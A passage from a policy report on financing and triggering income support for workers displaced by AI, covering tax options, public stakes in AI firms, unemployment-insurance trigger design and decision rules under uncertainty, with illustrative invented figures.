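| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Fewer workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the CBO projection |
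|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs go and others appear | 0.5 points | 2% | The richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Little of the improvement comes from AI's winners paying more tax. In the first scenario, higher revenue contributes only 2 of the 39 points, while about 30 come from public spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security pensions already being paid rise with prices but not with wages, so pensioners fall behind workers. If Congress kept spending in step with the economy, as it roughly has for most programmes outside pensions and health, much of the gain would disappear.

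In the last scenario, productivity growth speeds up by twice as much, but debt falls no further because capital income is taxed less than income from work. Dynan and colleagues assume that the government collects about 15% of the extra capital income, less than the 25.9% of their total income that the richest fifth pay. If the government collected 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower. Dynan and colleagues leave out the extra benefits that people without work would claim.

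Schemes funded from wages would do worse than the budget as a whole. Suppose a small country pays unemployment benefits from a 2% contribution on wages, and AI then makes the country a fifth richer while 60,000 more people lose their jobs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National output | $80 billion | $96 billion |
| People in work | 960,000 | 900,000 |
| Average wage | $50,000 | $45,000 |
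| Wages as a share of output | 60% | 42% |
| Contributions at 2% of wages | $960 million | $810 million |
| People out of work | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Benefits at $24,000 each | $960 million | $2.4 billion |

The fund is now short by almost $1.6 billion a year. Filling the gap from wages would require raising the contribution to 5.9%, which would make workers more expensive to employ just as firms are comparing them with chatbots. Income from capital has meanwhile grown from $32 billion to $55.5 billion, and a tax of about 7% on that increase would cover the shortfall.

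Economists disagree about whether labour's share will fall like this. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, show that the most a government can raise from taxing work, as a share of output, shrinks towards zero as capital's share approaches 100%. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, thinks such fears are overstated and advises governments not to change what they tax because of them. But even if wages kept their 60% share in the example, the fund would collect only $1.15 billion and still fall $1.25 billion short, because most of the gap comes from the extra claims.

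### Which sources pay when people need them

Whether anyone can pay for workers' losses depends on how much AI saves. If a chatbot handles a call for 50 cents instead of $2.10, the company saves $1.60, about three-quarters of what it used to spend on staff. If the chatbot costs $2.00 per call, the company saves 10 cents, and a government that took the whole saving could replace less than 5% of the lost wages. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models this link by having AI's productivity determine both how much workers lose and how much there is to tax.

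| Source | Jobs go and AI profits soar | Jobs go but AI saves little |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll contributions | Shrink as claims rise | Shrink as claims rise |
| Consumption tax | Grows when owners spend their gains | Falls as people without work spend less |
| Tax on capital income | Grows fast, unless owners move it abroad | Raises little extra |
| Tax on AI use | Grows with use | Grows with use, though the savings behind it are small |
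| Public stakes in AI firms | Grow most | Could lose money |
| Reserves in government bonds | Pay what they hold, then run out | Pay what they hold, then run out |
| Borrowing | A richer country repays it | Later taxpayers owe more and earn no more |

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption once AI has taken over much paid work. People who live off their shares would then pay tax when they spend, and the tax wouldn't discourage companies from building data centres. The tax alone would be hard on poor families, so Korinek and Lockwood would also pay everyone a flat sum. With a 20% tax and a payment of $5,000, a family that spends $20,000 gains $1,000, and one that spends $500,000 loses $95,000. But rich people save much of their income, so the tax on their AI gains might arrive years after workers who lost their jobs needed the money.

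Taxes on capital would bring in money sooner, but they can discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood separate the return an investor needs from anything above it, which economists call a rent. If a company would build a data centre for a 5% return but earns 15%, taxing the extra 10 points would not have stopped it. Tax offices find rents hard to identify, because a high return may only compensate for the risk of losing everything. Capital can also move abroad, and Dynan and colleagues warn that a country raising its rates alone will collect less and lose more growth than one acting with others.

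Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI itself only when people buy it for their own use. A household would pay the tax on its chatbot subscription, but a retailer would not pay it on a call-centre chatbot. Someone who wanted to slow automation would do the reverse. In a more distant future, advanced AI systems might use resources for their own purposes, leaving little human spending to tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could then tax the capital of those systems at perhaps 4% a year.

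Borrowing moves the cost to later generations, which is fair if AI makes them richer. In the last of the four scenarios, GDP is 35% higher after thirty years than it would otherwise be. Anthropic regards borrowing as the normal response to a sudden rise in unemployment, but wants steadier funding if the job losses last. The amount needed depends on who receives payments. Paying $15,000 a year to every American would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. Paying $25,000 to each of the roughly ten million people who lose work in the last scenario would cost about $250 billion, provided officials could identify them.

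### Public stakes and accounts

American politicians of both parties have spoken favorably about public ownership of part of the AI industry. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to hold half of the big AI companies (Hale, 2026, *'The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us'*). President Trump told reporters that a partnership with the companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

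In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, the blogger Cameron (2026) values the Sanders fund at $7 trillion. That is about $20,000 per American. Paying out 4% a year would give each person about $800, or $4,000 if the shares became five times as valuable. The payments would therefore be modest now but large if AI companies came to dominate the economy.

Dynan and colleagues see two advantages of government share ownership over a tax. Companies work hard to reduce their taxable profits but not their payments to shareholders, and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax more easily than it can give away shares. Share ownership also has serious drawbacks. A government that borrows to buy shares exposes taxpayers to losses if the shares fall, and it would have to decide which firms count as AI firms. It would also regulate companies it partly owned. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report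 Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises this conflict of interest about that smaller stake.

Anthropic prefers personal accounts, which might hold AI shares and which the government would open for children, young workers and people in exposed occupations. It admits that the accounts would grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. At a 5% return, $1,000 placed in a baby's account would grow to about $2,650 by age 20. If Helen, the 52-year-old administrator, received the same $1,000 and lost her job two years later, she would have about $1,100, a little over a week's pay.

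### Owning shares as insurance

A worker whose wage falls when AI succeeds would want to hedge, which means owning something that gains value at the same time. Helen stood to lose $150,000 over ten years if her pay fell from $50,000 to $35,000. If AI shares tripled in the same scenario, buying $75,000 of them beforehand would cover the loss. If AI disappointed and the shares halved, she would lose $37,500 but keep her salary.

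Few clerks have $75,000 to invest. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite estimates of American inequality on the Gini scale, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. The figure is 0.42 for income and above 0.9 for ownership of publicly traded shares. According to *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, much of the country's wealth depends on wages or on homes that people need wages to keep. The median American who loses a job would have less than $600 in liquid savings even if they had tripled those savings beforehand.

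AI shares are an imperfect hedge even for people who can afford them. If competition drives down the price of AI, the companies that use it and their customers get the savings, and AI firms' shares could fall while clerks lose their jobs. A fund that also held retailers and banks would gain from some of those savings.

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models what happens when all investors want this protection. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write the paper, apart from the preface, most of an appendix and a few corrections. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can do. Total consumption then rises by 50%, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. This makes an extra dollar worth about three times as much to them as before. AI shares pay much higher dividends after a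 singularity, so investors bid up their price. If the chance is 1% a year, investors pay $26.50 for each dollar of yearly dividends from AI companies and $13.30 for each dollar from other companies.

Investors cannot fully protect themselves, because founders and early backers hold much of the valuable stock privately, and some of the companies do not exist yet. Ordinary investors can usually buy shares only once a company goes public, when the price may already reflect much of the hoped-for success.

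Chen therefore considers a transfer after the event, in which the government taxes the AI owners' consumption and gives the money to everyone else. Here the household starts with 70 of every 100 units of consumption, the tax is 30%, and 27% of the money is lost to waste.

| | Modest jump | Huge jump |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumption afterwards | 150 | 1,000 |
| Household's part without a transfer | 53 | 35 |
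| Tax on AI owners | 29 | 290 |
| Amount that reaches the household | 21 | 211 |
| Household's part with the transfer | 74 | 246 |

Even a wasteful transfer leaves the household better off than it was at the start, and after the modest jump the AI owners still have more than twice their original 30. But the result assumes that owners don't leave the country or produce less, and that a government can still tax them once they are so much richer and probably more politically influential. The model also leaves out families without shares, because its household already trades them. Those families need the transfer more, since they have no hedge.

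Chen also argues that people who cannot insure themselves might sensibly vote to block AI even when it would probably benefit them. In the preface, Chen says this result is incorrect as written and holds only if there is no risk of human extinction. The worry is still reasonable, because a 30% chance of ruin can outweigh a 70% chance of doing better.

### Profits in one country, losses in another

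Suppose an American retailer pays Grace's employer in Nairobi $700 a month for her work, then replaces her with a chatbot that costs $100. The retailer saves $600 a month, and Kenya loses $700 in export earnings. Kenya could tax the AI services that Kenyans buy, but that tax wouldn't cover this chatbot, which serves American customers. Growiec and colleagues describe an economy in which foreigners own part of the AI. The profits on that part go abroad, so the effect on residents is the same as if the AI had kept the money. The researchers conclude that countries would have to coordinate to fund a basic income from capital.

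Foreign aid needs no new agreement, but it is unreliable insurance because donors can change how much they give. Most rich countries have never met the United Nations target for aid, and the United States closed its main aid agency in 2025. If a rich country's own clerks were losing work, it would probably have even less to spare for people in Nairobi.

Disaster funds pay out according to preset rules. Caribbean governments contribute to a joint fund that pays them within weeks of a severe hurricane or earthquake. African governments have a similar insurer for drought, but in 2016 it first calculated that it owed Malawi nothing, even though the country had declared a national disaster. The insurer paid after finding that farmers had planted a different kind of maize from the one in its model. A fund for lost call-centre exports could use export earnings as its trigger. But a hurricane rarely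 strikes every island in one year, while one chatbot could reduce exports from Kenya, India and the Philippines at the same time. The fund would therefore need members that gain from AI, and they would have little reason to join except generosity.

Tax treaties could make the payments compulsory. Talks led by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, produced a plan to let governments tax part of the largest companies' profits where their customers live, but it has not come into force. Even if it did, it would not help Grace, because the retailer's customers are in America. A minimum tax on multinationals has taken effect in many countries, though the G7 governments agreed in 2025 to exempt American-owned groups from its main rules.

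Companies can also promise to share exceptional profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause, but they have the strongest reason to rewrite the promise when the sums become large. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to the non-profit that controlled it. In 2025 it dropped the cap and gave the non-profit ordinary shares.

A poorer country could instead buy foreign shares through its pension funds, without asking anyone's permission. Growiec and colleagues leave this out of their model. If the loss of exports weakened Kenya's currency, shares priced in dollars would be worth more in shillings just when Kenya needed them. But at a 4% annual payout, replacing the $200 a month that Grace loses would take $60,000 of shares, or twelve and a half years of her old pay. If the shares became five times as valuable, $12,000 invested beforehand would be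 enough.

### What the AI companies propose

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents its ideas as a way to start a debate. They include taxes on robots, payments to citizens and safety nets that expand automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) suggests that AI companies may want insurance of their own against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money if the company failed, so it might hesitate to let that happen.

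Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, argues that it is in billionaires' own interest to support a well-designed progressive tax, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob" (quoted in Dynan and colleagues). Some academic work on the subject also has ties to AI companies. On its page for Korinek and Lockwood's paper, the Brookings Institution discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council and says the company had no input into the analysis.

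These interests are a reason to check who would pay under each proposal, though they don't make the proposals wrong. A 5% stake would cost OpenAI's existing shareholders once, while a tax on AI use would cost the company and its customers every year. Anthropic says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" but doesn't give an amount. It recommends the personal accounts outright, but lists a levy on AI use only as an idea to study for a time when unemployment has passed its historical peak. The payroll fund in the small country was already $1.6 billion short at 10%.

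## Choosing a package when the odds are unknown

Once a government knows who will pay, it still has to choose what to pay for, and the best choice depends on how fast AI takes over people's work. Suppose it could add no new protection, pay a standing transfer to people on low incomes, create a benefit that starts when a trigger is met, or slow the adoption of AI. The table gives an invented loss to society for each policy if disruption turns out to be mild, gradual or abrupt. The losses include workers' hardship, reduced output and money spent on people who didn't need it.

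| Policy | Mild | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Standing transfer | 30 | 35 | 60 |
| Triggered benefit | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Slowed adoption | 35 | 25 | 75 |

These numbers only illustrate how decision rules work. They are not evidence for or against any of the policies.

A government can rule out a policy if another does at least as well in every column and better in at least one. None of the four policies can be ruled out this way, even though slowed adoption is never the cheapest, so the government needs another rule for choosing among them.

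### Four decision rules

The most familiar rule is to guess the odds and choose the package with the lowest expected cost. With odds of 70% for mild disruption, 20% for gradual and 10% for abrupt, the triggered benefit has an expected cost of 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 80 = 15.5. The expected cost is 28 with no new protection, 34 with the standing transfer and 37 with slowed adoption.

This rule requires believable odds, which nobody can give under deep uncertainty. In *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, the economist Charles Manski uses "incredible certitude" for policy analysis that reaches exact answers from assumptions nobody can support. A government can still check how wrong its guess would have to be to change which package is cheaper. Here, the standing transfer would become cheaper only if the chance of abrupt disruption exceeded 53%, assuming mild disruption stayed 3.5 times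 as likely as gradual disruption.

Abraham Wald, a statistician, suggested in 1950 that people who don't know the odds could choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the standing transfer, which never costs more than 60. But the rule depends only on the worst case, so it would still favor the standing transfer if that policy cost 59 under mild disruption instead of 30. Critics have objected to the rule since 1951, according to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023). The rule can also make evidence useless. In a case from *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a government compares a policy whose results it knows with an untried one that might conceivably do worse, and the rule favors the known policy regardless of the data.

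Another statistician, Leonard Savage, proposed looking at regret, which is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have been. Under abrupt disruption the best policy costs 60 and the triggered benefit costs 80, so the triggered benefit has a regret of 20.

| Policy | Regret if mild | Regret if gradual | Regret if abrupt | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 0 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
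| Standing transfer | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Triggered benefit | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Slowed adoption | 35 | 5 | 15 | 35 |

The triggered benefit has the smallest maximum regret. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, favours minimising maximum regret in public policy because a choice with little regret in every case is never far from the best choice in any given case.

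The rule's weakness, which Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954, is that adding an option it rejects can change which of the other options it picks. Suppose an adviser proposes keeping a public job ready for every displaced worker, at a cost of 100, 70 and 40. The plan's regret under mild disruption is 100, so the government rejects it. But the plan also lowers the best cost under abrupt disruption to 40. This raises the triggered benefit's largest regret to 40 and leaves the standing transfer's at 30, so the government switches to the standing transfer. Manski replies that this kind of inconsistency matters only if it makes people worse off, and the rule still never needs to pick a policy that another beats in every case.

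A fourth rule applies when more information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that choices that can't be undone, such as flooding a valley for a dam, carry an extra cost because they remove the chance to use what people learn later. In the example, a government that could learn the future before choosing would pay 0, 20 or 60, with an expected cost of 10. That is 5.5 less than the expected cost of the triggered benefit, so with these odds the government should accept no more than 5.5 of extra cost to find out.

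The rule assumes that the information will arrive in time. Economists still disagree about AI's effect on jobs four years after ChatGPT's release, and a worker who sells his car while the government waits can't undo that either. According to NELP, it was too late for sweeping reform of unemployment insurance by the time claims surged in 2020. Waiting makes more sense if the government prepares meanwhile. Anthropic describes its plan as a way to "buy time", with each stage letting governments judge whether they need the next one.

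All four rules are limited to the outcomes a government has thought of. The table, for example, has no column for abrupt disruption during a debt crisis, when a government might be unable to pay a benefit it had promised.

### If the trigger fires late

Suppose disruption is abrupt and the trigger fires so late that families have already sold assets and fallen behind on rent, so the cost is 150 instead of 80.

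| Rule | Choice if the trigger is on time | Choice if it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Triggered benefit (15.5) | Triggered benefit (22.5) |
| Least-bad worst case | Standing transfer (60) | Standing transfer (60) |
| Least regret | Triggered benefit (20) | Standing transfer (30, against 90) |

The triggered benefit still has the lowest expected cost because the assumed chance of abrupt disruption is only 10%. But if that chance were a little over 20%, the standing transfer would be the best choice by that rule too, so a modest error in the guess now changes the answer.

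Spending a little to speed up payments could therefore be worthwhile. A new payment system that cost 3 and prevented the delay would save 70 under abrupt disruption, so it would pay for itself if the chance of abrupt disruption were above about 4%.

A government can also combine policies. Manski shows that when nobody knows which of two treatments works better, giving each to part of the population limits the damage from choosing wrongly. If the costs in the table scale in proportion to each policy's size, a mix of one-third standing transfer and two-thirds triggered benefit cuts the largest regret to about 13. With a late trigger, the best mix is about three-quarters standing transfer, with a largest regret of 24. Giving similar workers different benefits would seem unfair, but a government could pay everyone on a low income a small standing amount and add a triggered top-up. The costs may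 not scale in proportion, though, because even a small transfer needs a whole payment system.

### Choosing what to measure

A trigger needs an indicator that changes soon after people start losing income and reaches officials quickly. The figures below are for the United States.

| Indicator | When officials see it | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims by occupation | Within weeks | People who don't claim or don't qualify |
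| Hours worked | Early the following month | People whom firms dismiss outright or never hire |
| Vacancies | About five weeks after the month ends | People who take a worse job |
| Pay after a job loss | Often half a year or more after the loss | People who find no job |

Data on pay after job loss arrive late. If Joe lost his job in early January and started the $2,400 job in March, his first full quarter on lower pay would end in June, and his employer would typically have until the end of July to report it. These data are therefore more useful for deciding how long to continue wage insurance than for deciding when to start emergency payments.

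*Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's attempt to track claims by occupation. Claimants choose their old occupation from a menu, and the tracker matches it to AI exposure scores. Highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, compared with 27.8% in 2017–19. The researchers found no statewide surge by May 2026, but claims from exposed occupations had risen among graduates and in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technology firms were also cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic, so AI may explain only part of that rise.

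The researchers tested the tracker on six large employers that had announced mass layoffs because of AI. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs, and about 58% of the affected staff claimed within ten weeks, so the tracker can evidently detect a big layoff quickly. But the researchers started from layoffs they already knew about, so the test can't show how often claims rise for other reasons. Breakdowns by industry were also much slower. They ended in mid-2025, although the paper was published in June 2026.

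Payroll records show employment falling among young people in exposed occupations, but the tracker showed no disproportionate rise in their benefit claims, probably because fewer of them claim. Equitable Growth also reports that claims in 2026 did not rise when unemployment did. A trigger based only on claims would have missed the clearest sign of AI's effect so far, and it would have missed Lena, who has never had a job. Entry-level vacancies would be a better signal for people like her.

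Officials should also expect any indicator to change once money depends on it. If people from exposed occupations received longer benefits, a claimant who had done two kinds of work would report the exposed one. Basing the trigger on an occupation's total claims, but paying the longer benefits to everyone out of work, would remove that incentive.

### How American triggers have failed

The trigger for the Extended Benefits programme can switch off because unemployment has lasted too long. It requires the share of insured workers claiming regular benefits to be at least 5% and at least 120% of its level in the same period of the previous two years. Since 1980 that share has excluded people who have moved on to extended benefits, so it falls when many people have been out of work for more than six months, even if nobody has found a job.

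Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* that Minnesota's extended payments stopped in December 2020 because the official rate, which left out people on extensions, fell to 4.80%. Including them would have made the rate 7.41%. More than 25,000 people drew the benefit in its final week, though Congress soon voted further weeks. By late March 2021, the same flaw had ended payments early in 32 states and territories.

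States can also adopt a trigger based on the ordinary unemployment rate, but it too requires the rate to be higher than in earlier years. California's extended benefits ended in May 2012, with unemployment at 10.9%, because the rate was no longer rising, and nearly 100,000 people lost their payments. This rule would work especially badly for a lasting loss of office jobs. If unemployment rose to 9% and stayed there, the trigger would switch off after a few years because the rate would no longer be higher than in earlier years.

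Congress had to fix the programme during the 2007–09 recession and its aftermath. It paid the states' half of the cost, encouraged them to adopt the easier trigger and let them compare their unemployment rates with those from a year further back. Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, cite an estimate that more than two-thirds of the people who received extended benefits from 2008 to 2012 did so only because their states had adopted the easier trigger. Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, in *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, propose making such fixes permanent by dropping the comparison with earlier years and having the federal government pay the whole cost.

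### False alarms and missed shocks

A trigger with a low threshold fires earlier but gives more false alarms. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed one much like the half-point rule in the 2025 benefits bill, based on a three-month average of the unemployment rate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* reports that it would have fired within four months of the start of all nine American recessions since 1960. By contrast, unemployment did not reach the 6.5% that starts some extended benefits until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession. The Sahm rule gave a false alarm in 1976. It also fired in July 2024, but unemployment was only 4.0% in November 2026.

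*Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber) compares national and state versions of the rule. After the national trigger fired, no state's unemployment rate fell over the next six months, and in about half the cases it rose by at least a percentage point. The state triggers often fired when unemployment then stayed flat or fell, partly because early state estimates are unreliable. The paper recommends a national trigger, which suits recessions because they tend to hit most states together. But AI might eliminate many office jobs in a few cities while the national rate barely moved. For a single town, a notice of mass layoffs is probably a better trigger than any unemployment rate. Such notices also go to unions and local officials, according to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*.

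The right threshold depends on the costs of a late trigger and a false alarm. In the invented table, a late trigger adds 70 to the cost of abrupt disruption. Suppose a false alarm adds 10 to the cost of mild disruption. Mild disruption is seven times as likely as abrupt disruption, so the two mistakes have equal weight in the expected cost. Lowering the threshold is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a late trigger in an abrupt disruption by more percentage points than it raises the chance of a false alarm in a mild one.

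Extending unemployment benefits in a false alarm may raise unemployment more than studies of recessions suggest. Congdon and Vroman cite an estimate that extensions raised unemployment by only 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011, when about 9% of the labour force was out of work. But *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* finds that an extension has little effect when benefits already last a long time and a substantial effect when they are short, as they usually are when a false alarm occurs.

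Using two indicators helps, but officials have to decide how to combine them. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 30% chance of missing a real shock, and their errors are independent. If either one can start payments, the chance of a false alarm is 19% and the chance of missing a shock is 9%. If payments require both, those chances become 1% and 51%. A government could take cheap steps, such as registering households and making one small payment, when either indicator signals a shock, and require both before it commits to a year of benefits.

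### Who may switch payments off

Congress has often extended unemployment benefits through emergency laws, and it has timed them fairly well. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated 18 automatic schemes for 2001 to 2015. For the same total cost, benefits were paid when jobs were scarcer, on average, under the emergency laws than under the automatic schemes. This counts against the usual claim that legislators always act too late.

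The emergency laws were much worse at providing steady support. They lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012 and again in early 2021, and in January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. During the lapses in 2010, many people stopped filing claims and had to apply again. Congdon and Vroman report that poverty among affected families rose by 13 percentage points when their benefits ran out. The main benefit of an automatic scheme would be protecting people from such gaps. By the simulation's estimate, it would cost almost nothing extra, because Congress ends up paying for extensions anyway. Official cost estimates don't reflect this because they compare the scheme with current law, which doesn't include emergency extensions.

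These failures suggest some rules for ending payments:

- The payments should stop only after the indicator has stayed below its threshold for several months, so that one unreliable figure can't end them.
- Anyone already receiving the benefit should keep the weeks they were promised. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues call this a soft landing.
- Legislators should be able to close the scheme to new claimants by a vote, but ministers should not be able to suspend it.
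- An independent statistics office should publish the indicator, and the department that pays the benefit should have no power to redefine it.

### Whose losses should count more

The invented table counts a dollar of loss the same whoever bears it. Many cost-benefit studies add up what each person would pay for a policy, and Manski points out that this favours the rich, who can pay more. Defenders of the method argue that the winners could compensate the losers, but this helps the losers only if they are actually paid.

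A government can instead give more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. If the poorest households spend half as much as others and γ, the measure of risk aversion used earlier, is 2, a dollar is worth four times (2²) as much to them as to others. The bracketed figures in the table below, also invented, are the part of each cost that the poorest bear.

| Policy | Mild | Gradual | Abrupt | Expected cost, counted equally | Expected cost, poorest counted four times |
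|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 0 (0) | 40 (20) | 200 (100) | 28 | 70 |
| Standing transfer | 30 (0) | 35 (5) | 60 (10) | 34 | 40 |
| Triggered benefit | 5 (5) | 20 (15) | 80 (50) | 15.5 | 50 |
| Slowed adoption | 35 (5) | 25 (5) | 75 (35) | 37 | 61 |

The standing transfer now has the lowest expected cost, as well as the least-bad worst case and the least regret. If γ were 1, the weight would be only two, and the triggered benefit would still have the lowest expected cost, at 27 against 36. The ranking changes at a weight of about three.

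The best choice changes because the example assumes that the triggered benefit misses many of the poorest, as American unemployment insurance does. A government that opened the benefit to new entrants and the self-employed could reduce the figures in brackets and make the triggered benefit the best choice again. Weighting can therefore show which gaps in a policy are most worth closing.

Income alone is a poor basis for the weights. Ana and Joe earned the same but were not equally protected, so officials could base the weights on how many months a household could manage without pay. Whose losses a table includes also depends on national borders. Grace earned $400 a month in Nairobi when Joe earned $3,000, so a dollar she lost would count 7.5 times as much as one he lost with a γ of 1, and about 56 times as much with a γ of 2. However, an American government would normally leave her losses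 out of its table.

### Which tools fit which shock

| Kind of loss | Tools that fit | What they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, few people | Savings and ordinary unemployment benefits | Vacancies in similar work |
| Temporary, many people | Longer benefits that start automatically, which the government pays for by borrowing | A trigger that fires on time |
| Lasting, few people | Wage insurance and training | New jobs, even if they pay less |
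| Lasting, many people | A standing transfer, and slower adoption for a limited time | Taxes that don't shrink with wages |
| A first job that never came | A jobseeker's allowance | Young people knowing they can claim |
| Lost trade for unregistered workers | Cash payments through phones or local surveys | Lists that officials make before the shock |

Nobody can tell at first whether a loss is temporary or lasting, so officials can't know which package fits. They can instead adjust benefits over time. Anthropic suggests that in a severe and lengthy shock, benefits should move towards a common floor the longer they are paid, instead of following old wages indefinitely. Ana might receive $1,500 a month for the first year and $1,100 after that, while someone whose benefit started at $900 would move up to $1,100. Neither would have to prove that her old trade had gone for good.

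Policies that slow adoption are harder to delay until there is more evidence. Anthropic would support rules on the pace of displacement once disruption reached the level it associates with about 10% unemployment. By then many firms would already have installed chatbots, and a tax on new ones would not bring back the jobs they had replaced. In most of the pacing models, the tax starts early, before anyone can be sure it is necessary. A small tax with a fixed end date costs little if disruption turns out to be mild, and a government could raise it later if vacancies for office work kept falling.
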